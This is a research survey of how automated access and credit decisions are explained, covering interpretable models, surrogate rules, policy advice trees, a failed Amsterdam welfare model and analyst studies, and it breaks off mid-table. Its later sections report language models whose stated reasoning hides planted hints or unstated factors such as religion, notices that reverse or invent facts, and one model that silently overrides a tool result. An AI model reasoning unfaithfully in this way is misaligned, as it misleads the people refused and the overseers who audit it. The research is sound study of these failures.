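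A single counterfactual also doesn't show how the model treats values between the current one and the suggested one, or values beyond it. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job but not those who have spent five or more. A borrower who is advised to stay for two years, and stays for five to be safe, would be rejected.

A counterfactual also does not show that the rule behind it is sensible. Ustun and colleagues listed changes that would have reversed a credit model's refusal of a 28-year-old. One was to have one payment made 60 to 89 days late instead of none. The list was faithful to the model, but no lender would want to defend that reason. The engineer's refusal sounds more sensible, since thieves do use unfamiliar devices at odd hours. But to judge whether a request from a new laptop at night should add 50 points, she would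 need to know how many such requests had come from thieves and how many from colleagues working late.

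## Models and rules that can be read directly

Organisations need attributions and counterfactuals only when people can't read the model itself. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that organisations should use interpretable models wherever a decision has serious consequences. An interpretable model is one that people can follow from inputs to result, such as a short list of rules, a table of points or a sum of curves. It serves as its own explanation, so nobody has to test whether the explanation is faithful.

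Rudin argues that a separate explanation can't match an opaque model everywhere, because if it did, the organisation could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches for 90 per cent of people, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and nobody can tell which group a given person is in. This argument is strongest against surrogate models. A counterfactual that the organisation has checked against the model is exactly true, though it covers only one change.

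An explanation can also match a model's results while calculating them differently. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores of COMPAS, a tool that rates American defendants. Race mattered in the formula, so ProPublica claimed that COMPAS relied on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not have used race, since age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data.

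Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from Florida records. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A defendant could check these rules in a minute. On the Florida records, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1 per cent of those factors, about 73 per cent of COMPAS forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error.

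COMPAS might be readable too, since experts designed it by hand and, according to Rudin, its documentation suggests a model that people could interpret. But the company keeps the model secret.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin argues that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data differed by at most 1 per cent. Reading the models exposed faults in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

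Broader comparisons find that the best opaque models outperform readable ones on average. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets and rated them with Elo points, as in chess. The explainable boosting machine, a readable model that adds up curves, reached 1,292 points at its best. CatBoost, an opaque model made of many decision trees, reached 1,489, so it should beat the explainable boosting machine in about three comparisons out of four. The readable model still finished ahead of random forests (1,201) and far ahead of linear models (919).

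The best opaque models have improved since then. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) presents a neural network that outperforms every other model on TabArena, and a slower version that leads all other developers' models by more than 200 points.

The gap can nearly disappear on a particular task. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports that an explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 in screening for heart disease, against 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8440 for TabICL, a neural network of the same general kind as TabPFN-3. The explainable boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL needed over 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

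Some of the gap comes from interactions between features, which a simple sum of curves leaves out. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces CALM, a model in which a feature's curve can change with the value of another feature. CALM closed a median of 31 per cent of the gap between additive models and a leading opaque model when predicting categories, and 37 per cent when predicting numbers. Deeper versions can close more of the gap but add more curves to read.

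An organisation that tries one readable model and finds it worse has learned little about how well others would perform. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking among them for yes-or-no predictions. Methods that search for the smallest possible model took much longer to train.

None of these comparisons establishes whether interpretable models can match the accuracy of opaque ones for access scores. TabArena leaves out data in which the order of events matters, while a fraud or login model has to keep working as thieves change their methods. Rudin suggests a law against using an opaque model when an equally accurate interpretable one exists, or, as a weaker measure, a duty to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The weaker measure suits this evidence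 better because the accuracy gap differs so much between tasks, and it would also give an auditor a figure to check.

### Points, curves and written rules

A scorecard gives each fact about a person a whole number of points. Rudin reproduces a five-line scorecard for which an algorithm called RiskSLIM used data to choose the lines and their points. A 22-year-old leaving prison with two prior arrests, neither for violating a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for age. A total of two points corresponds to a 73.1 per cent risk of arrest within three years. At 30, the same person would have one point and a risk of 50 per cent.

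Algorithms that learn short models have to weigh errors against length. Rudin writes the goal as

minimise (share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds another rule or line only if the addition removes errors on at least 1 per cent of the cases. The search is hard because there are an enormous number of possible models, but CORELS found its best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

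The engineer's formula is already close to a scorecard. Without the 10 points that everyone gets, and with everything divided by five, it becomes:

| Line | Points |
|---|---|
| New device | 4 |
| Unusual hour | 2 |
| High data volume | 3 |
| New device at an unusual hour | 6 more |
| **Refuse at** | **10 or more** |

The interaction has its own line, so she can see that the combination added more to her score than any single feature. Her total is 15. A shorter card would give one point for a new device and one for an unusual hour, and refuse at two points. It makes the same decision in all eight possible cases. But if her employer lowered the original threshold from 60 to 40, the full formula would also refuse a large request from a new device at a usual hour, and the short card would not.

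Points work less well for a quantity such as gigabytes, where the effect may rise and fall. An additive model learns a curve for each feature:

g(p) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here p is the predicted probability and g converts it to a scale on which effects add up. β₀ is the starting value, each f with one input is a curve, and each f with two inputs is an interaction. The explainable boosting machine, from Microsoft Research, is a model of this type. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its explanations of single predictions as exact because the model only adds contributions.

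A plotted curve can show the engineer how her score would change if she asked for less than 10 gigabytes of data, which attribution could not do in the earlier example of systems A and B. System A's curve is a straight line from 0 points at 0 gigabytes to 20 points at 10. System B's climbs to 30 points at 5 gigabytes and then slopes down to 20 at 10. She can see from the curves that a request for 8 gigabytes gets 16 points in system A and 24 in system B.

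An interaction needs a grid, usually a coloured map for continuous features. For the engineer's device and hour, the grid has four cells, which show the points that the two features add together:

| | Usual hour | Unusual hour |
|---|---|---|
| Known device | 0 | 10 |
| New device | 20 | 60 |

CALM would split this into two statements, that a new device adds 20 points at a usual hour and that it adds 50 at an unusual one. Software may instead show the interaction separately from the single-feature effects, and the numbers then depend on the convention used to divide the points between them. The engineer's formula gives the new device 20 points, the unusual hour 10 and the combination 30. The same scores result from giving the device 35 and the hour 25, with a starting value of 2.5 and a correction of +7.5 when both features are present or both absent and −7.5 when only one is present. A grid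 showing the total points for each combination of device and hour avoids this confusion.

Another design keeps the learned score but limits its effect on decisions. A written policy might refuse requests from unregistered devices outside a person's shift, and require a second proof of identity whenever the score is 60 or more. A high score can then delay access but can't cause a refusal, so every refusal has a reason that people can read. The drawback is that a thief with a registered laptop and the means to pass the extra check gets in, however high the score. An organisation that wants to refuse requests based on the score could at least compute it with a readable model. DEBAC, an access system for wireless networks, uses explainable boosting machines to produce its trust scores.

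### Imitating an opaque model with rules

If an organisation keeps its opaque model, it can train a surrogate to imitate it, like the decision tree fitted to the access control network described earlier. That tree tried to cover every request. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, build a new tree for each decision instead. Their method, LORE, works as follows:

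1. Create artificial cases close to the person's, half with the same decision and half with the opposite one. The software repeatedly mixes and alters cases, keeping those that best meet these aims.
2. Train a small decision tree on the opaque model's answers to these cases.
3. Follow the person's path through the tree and present its conditions as the rule behind the decision.
4. Find the paths to the opposite decision that require the fewest changed conditions.

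In their loan example, a 22-year-old without a job or a car asks for 10,000. The lender refuses people aged 25 or under who have no job and want more than 5,000. It would approve the loan if the applicant were over 25 and asked for no more than 5,000, or had a job as a clerk and a car. The explanation combines a reason with counterfactuals, and the ranges tell the applicant more than a single altered profile would.

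Guidotti and colleagues use several measures of agreement between the tree and the opaque model. "Fidelity" is agreement on the artificial cases, and a "hit" is agreement on the actual person. On German credit data, the local trees had a fidelity of 0.988, compared with 0.571 for one tree covering everyone, but their hit rate was only 92.5 per cent. For about one applicant in 13, the tree gave the opposite decision to the model, so its rule explained a decision that the model had not made.

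The advice was less reliable than the rules. Across the datasets and models, the opaque model agreed with the tree on only 59 per cent of the altered profiles. In the other cases, the suggested change would not have reversed the decision. An organisation can catch both faults by running the person's real and altered profiles through the opaque model before it sends the explanation.

Overall agreement can look high even when a surrogate is useless to the people refused. Suppose a model refuses 300 of 10,000 requests, and a surrogate agrees with it on 95 per cent of them:

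| | Model refuses | Model grants |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate refuses | 100 | 300 |
| Surrogate grants | 200 | 9,400 |

Only 100 of the 9,500 agreements are refusals. The surrogate cannot explain the other 200 refusals, because it would have granted those requests. A surrogate that granted every request would score higher on this measure, with 97 per cent agreement, but would explain no refusals.

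Guidotti and colleagues use the F1 score, which ignores cases where both grant:

F1 = 2 × shared refusals / (2 × shared refusals + disagreements)

Here it is 200 / (200 + 500), or about 0.29. An auditor told that a surrogate is "95 per cent faithful" should ask for the agreement rate among refusals alone, which is one in three in this example.

### EXTree: advice from a written policy

A person refused access under a written policy may still be told only "access denied". A large organisation can have thousands of rules, and the person usually sees none of them. *EXTree* (Chowdary and Sural, 2026) arranges such rules in a tree so that software can find a useful answer. Each level tests one attribute, such as role or department, and a request moves down until it reaches permission or has no branch to follow. If it has no branch to follow, the software searches from that point for nearby branches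 that lead to permission.

An administrator rates how hard each attribute is to change. In the paper's example, completing training is rated 20, changing department 50, clearance 70 and role 80. The software can search for a workable set of changes in four ways. "Depth-first" explores branch by branch and stops at the first set that works, while "depth-best" continues within its limits and picks the easiest set. "Change-first" tries easy changes first and stops when one works, while "change-best" checks all the options within its limits.

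The example also shows that the advice can be strange. The system refuses a manager in human resources with medium clearance. The advice from both depth-based searches is to lower the clearance, at a cost of 70, and the advice from both change-based searches is to move to Finance, at a cost of 50. Few managers would do either to open a file, and the move to Finance would not satisfy the three rules that the paper lists for this policy.

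Chowdary and Sural tested the method on two artificial policies, with 1,000 and 2,000 rules, and on a healthcare policy with six. They compared three ways of ordering the attributes in the tree. An entropy-based tree starts with the attributes that best separate the outcomes, as ordinary decision trees do. Of the other two, one starts with the attributes that are hardest to change and the other with those that are easiest to change. The table gives the results with the change-first search.

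| Policy | Order of attributes | Refusals with advice found | Average number of changes | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 1,000 rules | Entropy-based | 0% | – | – |
| | Hardest to change first | 95% | 3.64 | 1.23 |
| | Easiest to change first | 93% | 3.66 | 7.57 |
| Artificial, 2,000 rules | Entropy-based | 80% | 7.19 | 23.77 |
| | Hardest to change first | 100% | 3.78 | 2.22 |
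| | Easiest to change first | 100% | 3.98 | 10.90 |
| Healthcare, 6 rules | Entropy-based | 100% | 1.36 | 0.05 |
| | Hardest to change first | 100% | 1.36 | 0.04 |
| | Easiest to change first | 100% | 1.00 | 0.13 |

Putting role and similar attributes at the top of the tree helps because a request that fails further down has already passed those tests, so the search can stay among attributes that the person has some chance of changing. The order made little difference to how fast the system decided requests, so an organisation could choose the tree that gives better advice.

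The success rates are more impressive than the advice. On the artificial policies, even the best trees produced advice with between three and four changes on average, which is a lot for one request. The researchers set the costs themselves and did not test the advice on refused users or in a working system. EXTree also cannot explain a learned score, so if the score were one of the attributes, the advice might be to lower it without any explanation of how.

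Administrators can hide attribute values that would reveal sensitive rules, but this also reduces the advice available, because the search avoids any path through hidden values. On the smaller artificial policy, the software found advice for every refusal in the test when 80 per cent of the values were visible. The share fell to 53 per cent when half were visible, and to zero when 30 per cent or less were visible.

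### Smart Check: a readable model on trial

Amsterdam tested a readable model, Smart Check, on real welfare applicants. The city began designing it in 2019 to score applications and decide which ones needed investigation. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine with 15 features, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file, and it flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants or visit their homes, but a flag was not itself a rejection.

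The city left out gender, nationality and age, and gave several versions of the model to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and its partners, who had examined a similar system in Rotterdam. The reporters could invent an applicant and see how the model would score them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). A council representing benefit recipients persuaded the city to drop some features, including age. A list of inputs would have been enough to object to those features, even if the model had been opaque. The council still wanted the project stopped, arguing that it was disproportionate when only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

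Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on recent applications and had staff check the results. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. None of the 15 curves was for nationality. The city found the bias only by counting mistakes by group, which it could have done with any model.

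The city then reweighted the training cases to offset this bias, and the gap between nationalities almost disappeared. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, a public notice about Smart Check, said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and chose cases better than staff did. The notice was still online in September 2025, two years after the trial, with the status "out of use".

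In the live trial in the summer of 2023, the model processed nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports found that it was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The model sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project, which had cost roughly 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 euros for a consultancy.

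The city could not have judged the quality of its training data from the curves. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which the city admitted staff had labelled partly by subjective judgment. More than half were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was therefore too low, which would explain the extra investigations and would have been easy to fix. The reversed bias is harder to explain, even for people who can read every curve.

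Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, although its own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. The city learned this by counting the caseworkers' mistakes by group too, which did not require explaining how any of them reached a decision.

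## Reasons written by language models

Few people who are refused access want a list of shares or a set of curves. A language model can turn either into plain sentences, and in some systems it also reads the request, makes the decision and writes the reasons for it. The organisation can check the notice against the recorded score and inputs if a separate model computed the score, but it has no such record for checking the reasons if the language model made the decision.

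Microsoft's *Access Review Agent* describes a tool that helped managers decide which staff should keep their access to groups and applications. A fixed scoring procedure recommended approval or denial from signals such as whether the person had signed in, had left the company or had recently changed jobs. The language model only turned these signals into a short justification, and the manager made the final decision in a chat window. The recommendation could differ from the one on Microsoft's ordinary review page. Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the preview in March 2026, after customer feedback.

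In security alert triage, the language model itself can decide whether to close an alert or pass it to an analyst. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. In the design tested in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), the model receives the alert, the last 25 events behind it, and the person's role, usual hours and on-call status. The system closes the alert if the model returns "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, or 0.9 in one configuration. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tests models that must also search the security logs for evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) found that GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms in two datasets. However, a model can give the wrong reasons for a correct verdict.

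### Reversed, invented and missing facts

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) measures how often generated notices are wrong. Five language models each wrote notices for the same 400 unfavourable decisions, 100 from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education. Each prompt contained the person's data and the three features with the largest SHAP values. Another language model extracted the facts from each notice for comparison with the prompt. The table gives the results as percentages.

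| Language model | Values correct | Direction of effect correct | Rank correct | Top three features mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 99.9 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 97.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 94.3 |

With three features per notice, at most about 4 in 100 of Claude's notices got a feature's direction wrong, while GPT-4o mini averaged more than 0.8 such errors per notice. The more expensive models did better, so today's best models would probably make fewer mistakes. But an organisation that sends millions of notices has a reason to choose a cheaper one.

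In 86 per cent of the reversals, the notice presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them, which made the refusal sound more reasonable. For example, having no checking account helped applicants in the German credit data, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. An applicant has no reason to doubt such a notice and might open a checking account that doesn't help.

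Some notices contained invented facts. In a third of the student cases, all three top features pointed towards passing. The risk model assigned students to remedial classes at a predicted failure risk of only 10 per cent, so the low threshold was probably the better explanation. Both Mistral models instead described favourable features as risks, and some students who had never failed a class were told that they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini wrote that employees who had outside job offers "have had limited external offers".

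The errors also affected some groups more than others. In the employment data, GPT-4o mini reversed the effect of having one to five years' experience in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so only 37 per cent of women, compared with 70 per cent of men, received notices that gave the right direction for the most important feature's effect. Withholding gender from the prompt does not prevent such errors, because the experience figure triggers them. It did remove a different fault in Claude's law school notices, which told 38 per cent of non-white applicants, but only 12 per cent of white ones, that race and gender had played no role. This disclaimer took up space under a 250-word limit, so those notices explained less.

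An organisation can catch many of these mistakes before it sends a notice. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the draft, compares them with the SHAP table and returns corrections to the writing model. The extraction can also fail. When Van den Bulck and colleagues inspected 100 of their extractions by hand, 94 were fully correct.

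This kind of check can't cover explanations of why a feature matters. A notice might tell the engineer that her new device raised her score because thieves often use unfamiliar laptops. The attribution shows only that the device added 35 points. The language model added the explanation about thieves, which may be true but may not be why the device added those points. Stating the points without a cause would be safer, even if the notice reads less smoothly.

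### Planting a cue

When a language model makes the decision, its reasons often take the form of a chain of thought, which is text that it produces before its answer. Researchers test whether this text is faithful as follows:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option A.
3. If the answer switches to the one in the cue, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

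The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue, usually corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. An employer could run the same test on a triage model by adding a colleague's comment to the file.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that cues such as an expert's suggested answer changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied it to models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including the user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and leaked grading code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that changed its answer only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, so detail isn't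 evidence that an explanation is faithful.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. In a keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts contained acknowledgements, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. Someone refused access would normally receive only the answer, so even a faithful chain of thought may not help them.

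Anthropic had reported that its newer models used such hints much less, which made the test less informative. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a project at Redwood Research, tested thirty models and found that all of them still followed some incorrect hints. Claude Fable 5 followed them more often than any other Claude model tested. The GPT-5.6 models also followed them comparatively often and rarely mentioned the hints.

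These rates are less precise than they look. The companies show only a summary of the newest models' reasoning, which may leave out a mention of the hint. The result also depends on which language model judges the reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 rated DeepSeek-R1 as far more faithful than the 2025 study had, while the older Claude 3 Opus, given the same transcripts, came close to the 2025 study's figure.

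A language model's written reasons may be less faithful in access decisions than in quizzes, because the evidence comes from logs and records. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models clues about a user's preferences. The clues appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, as plain summaries or raw material such as emails. When the answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to disclose this if the clue came from a tool or from raw material. The gap in disclosure between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that their reasoning would be monitored did not reliably close it. The questions were about opinions, not security, but a triage model receives most of its evidence as raw material from tools, the form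 these models disclosed least.

### A sentence about religion

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on loan, hiring and university admission decisions. Their software proposes factors that might matter, creates two versions of each application that differ in one factor, and compares the decisions. A factor counts as an unstated bias if it shifts decisions significantly and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped.

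In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence said they belonged to a minority religion rather than a majority one, a net difference of about 90 approvals over 2,500 applications. When changing the religion changed the decision, the model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of responses. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. The rejected applicant could have checked the stated reason and found nothing wrong with it.

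The test can only find factors that the software proposes, and an unstated factor isn't always improper. The stated reasoning also varied between models. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the others, sometimes calling them irrelevant.

### Stated reasons still help people predict

A model's stated reasons can leave things out and still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether they help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They measured

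gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an observer predicts 80 per cent of a model's decisions correctly without its explanations and 86 per cent with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as health and income, gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than those that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers.

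The observers were language models, so people might gain more or less from the explanations. Depending on the model, 5 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. A security team that reads hundreds of explanations would probably still learn something about how its triage model behaves, but the engineer sees only one.

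### What the model's internal activity can add

Someone with full model access can also study activations, the numbers a model computes between input and output. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that adding realistic details such as company names to hiring prompts produced differences in interview rates of up to 12 per cent by race and gender. There was no sign of these differences in the models' stated reasoning. Neutralising patterns in the activations that were correlated with race and gender reduced the differences to below 2.5 per cent in every case, which is good evidence that those patterns had affected the decisions.

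A newer method puts activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. Training minimises

average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The researchers used the method on a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to report a calculation from a tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool's result, and a separate analysis of its activations supported this. An auditor could look for the same fault in a triage model that ignores a log entry.

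But the descriptions can be wrong. When the researchers checked claims about the text the model had read, a substantial share were false. General themes were more reliable than specific details, and so were claims that recurred at several points in the text. Nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends confirming them by other methods, and says the technique takes too much computation to run on every word of a long transcript.

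Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal because a description can meet it by containing enough information to rebuild the activation, even if it misdescribes what the activation does. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found a related problem with earlier methods of this kind. On some standard tests, a model given only the input text did as well as the methods that read activations. A description that mentions the engineer's unusual hour may therefore show only that the hour was in her file.

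A stronger test is to change the model's internal state and see whether its decision changes. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment in which a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answered Austin. When researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California, it answered Sacramento. The experiment took a great deal of human work for one prompt, and such changes don't always succeed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a planned rhyme only about half the time.

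For a single refusal, an internal reading can give investigators a lead but can't confirm the stated reason. If a reading mentioned the engineer's nationality, her employer should investigate, but it wouldn't prove that nationality had decided her case. A reading that didn't mention it wouldn't rule it out, because the method examines only one layer and recovers 60 to 80 per cent of the variation there. An employer that rents the model from a supplier usually can't see the activations, but it can test the suspicion more directly by resubmitting her file many times with a different nationality and counting the refusals.

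### Human officials also reconstruct their reasons

*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, argues that people hold AI to a standard that human decision-makers don't meet. A loan officer may not know how much her view of the economy affected a refusal, or why she doubted an applicant's side income. US credit law requires lenders to give only the main reasons. The firm suggests that if a model can list the two factors that most affected its score for a CV, that may be as much as anyone could expect from a human reviewer.

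Šekrst and Geld cite psychological research showing that people's accounts of their own thinking can differ from the process that produced their decisions. Human decisions are not a safe benchmark either. In the immigration test in *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), language models wrote that gender should not matter but slightly favoured women, much as human evaluators had. The human evaluators had also marked down applicants from Sudan, Somalia and Iraq, but the models did not.

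But Debevoise's example assumes that the two named factors are the right ones, and the firm itself thinks that a language model's account of its own output "almost certainly won't be accurate". Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that this view is too pessimistic, but they don't show that any particular account is reliable. An organisation that uses a separate scoring model can give a better explanation than either a human or a language model, because it can calculate what would have changed the score.

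The comparison with humans is also weaker when one model decides millions of cases. A preference of 3.7 percentage points changes the outcome for a net 37,000 people in every million. Officials differ from one another, so some of their individual biases cancel out, though shared ones don't. A person refused by one official can ask another to review the case, but if the same language model handles the appeal, it may well repeat the preference and produce another plausible reason.

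A model is much easier to test than a person. It can be given the same 2,500 files twice, with one sentence changed, whereas a loan officer would probably notice. The limits of human self-knowledge reasonably excuse an incomplete account of one decision, but they don't excuse an organisation from running this test on a model it uses for millions of decisions.

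## What reviewers and refused users do with explanations

Many organisations send doubtful cases to a human reviewer with an explanation of the score, which is meant to help the reviewer notice when the model is wrong. Researchers have mostly found that people who see explanations agree with the model more often, or feel more confident, without catching more of its mistakes. Their experiments used simulated work or past cases, so they are only indirect evidence about live access decisions.

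### What security staff say they want

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 people who use, manage or build security tools. The interviewers described several kinds of explanation, including lists of important features, the model's confidence and similar past cases. The practitioners thought these would help them check the model's reasoning against their own, but they also wanted context about the attack and help deciding what to do next. One engineer worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Written rules weren't always easier to understand; one manager described having to track down whoever wrote a rule to find out what its alert meant.

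*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 security analysts and interviewed 24. When they first looked at an alert, analysts wanted a short summary and next steps, and had little use for detailed feature scores. They would also accept less accurate results if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This is worrying because an explanation can seem relevant even when the verdict is wrong.

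In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organisations about language models, and over-reliance was a central concern. As staff delegate more to the models, practitioners worry less about false alarms and more about attacks that nobody notices. But people in interviews report what they think they do. A manager told Mink and colleagues that everyone investigates before reacting, for example, but that may not be true on a busy night shift.

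### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment closest to real access decisions. An online retailer scores each purchase from 0 to 1,000, accepts those below 500 and refuses those above 617. Human analysts review the purchases in between. Three of these analysts judged past transactions under seven conditions, with 500 transactions in each. In every condition they had the raw records, including addresses and the card's history, and could approve a purchase, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

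Each explanation listed six features. Three conditions used real attribution methods: SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, which works on decision trees. Two others used random features or plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

| What the analysts saw | Average time (seconds) | Genuine purchases declined (%) | Fraud caught (%) | Purchases escalated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
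| Records only | 79.2 | 18.7 | 48.6 | 5.9 |
| Records and score | 51.3 | 12.0 | 49.3 | 2.2 |
| With SHAP | 67.3 | 10.6 | 38.4 | 3.2 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 12.1 | 40.5 | 2.8 |
| With LIME | 57.7 | 8.0 | 38.7 | 2.6 |
| With random features | 56.3 | 10.0 | 38.7 | 1.2 |
| With irrelevant features | 62.2 | 9.5 | 29.9 | 1.6 |

The score on its own made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding real explanations slowed them down without significantly improving their decisions, and they performed about as well when the explanations showed random or irrelevant features. But real explanations made them more confident. They said they were sure of 24 per cent of their decisions with the score alone and 36 per cent with LIME.

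The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm. About 15 per cent of the transactions were fraudulent, or 75 in each condition, so the drop in the share of fraud caught, from 49 to 38 per cent, amounts to about eight transactions. The analysts also saw the explanations last, after practising on the other conditions.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), an earlier experiment with the same three analysts, found that explanations improved accuracy. But half of its transactions were fraudulent, far more than the analysts normally see, and the analysts could not escalate cases. When Amarasinghe and colleagues used a realistic fraud rate and allowed escalation, the improvement disappeared.

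Counterfactuals did better in a small test reported in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026). Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation. They were right 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence, 71 per cent with a written rationale, 78 per cent with a counterfactual, and 82 per cent with a confidence display and an optional rationale. Some counterfactuals had sliders that let participants change an input and watch the result, which is closer to testing the model than to reading an explanation of it.

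This evidence is encouraging but thin. Rajhans works for a security vendor, and nobody in the experiment judged alerts without an explanation. The results also aren't reported separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong, so the extra accuracy could have come from participants following good advice more often.

### A borrowed reason for a wrong verdict

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) separates the AI's correct verdicts from its mistakes. Microsoft ran the trial on its own product, which sorts emails that staff have reported as suspicious. The 167 professional analysts each judged 25 real emails. One group worked without the AI, another saw its verdict and could open a short rationale, and a third got the emails in the AI's order but did not know that an AI was involved.

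The AI had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and attaching a rationale from another email. For example, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 got the rationale for a harmless email from Microsoft 365. The table shows how often analysts reached the same answer as the AI.

| Email and AI verdict | Analysts without the AI (%) | Analysts shown verdict and rationale (%) |
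|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly marked | 82 | 88 |
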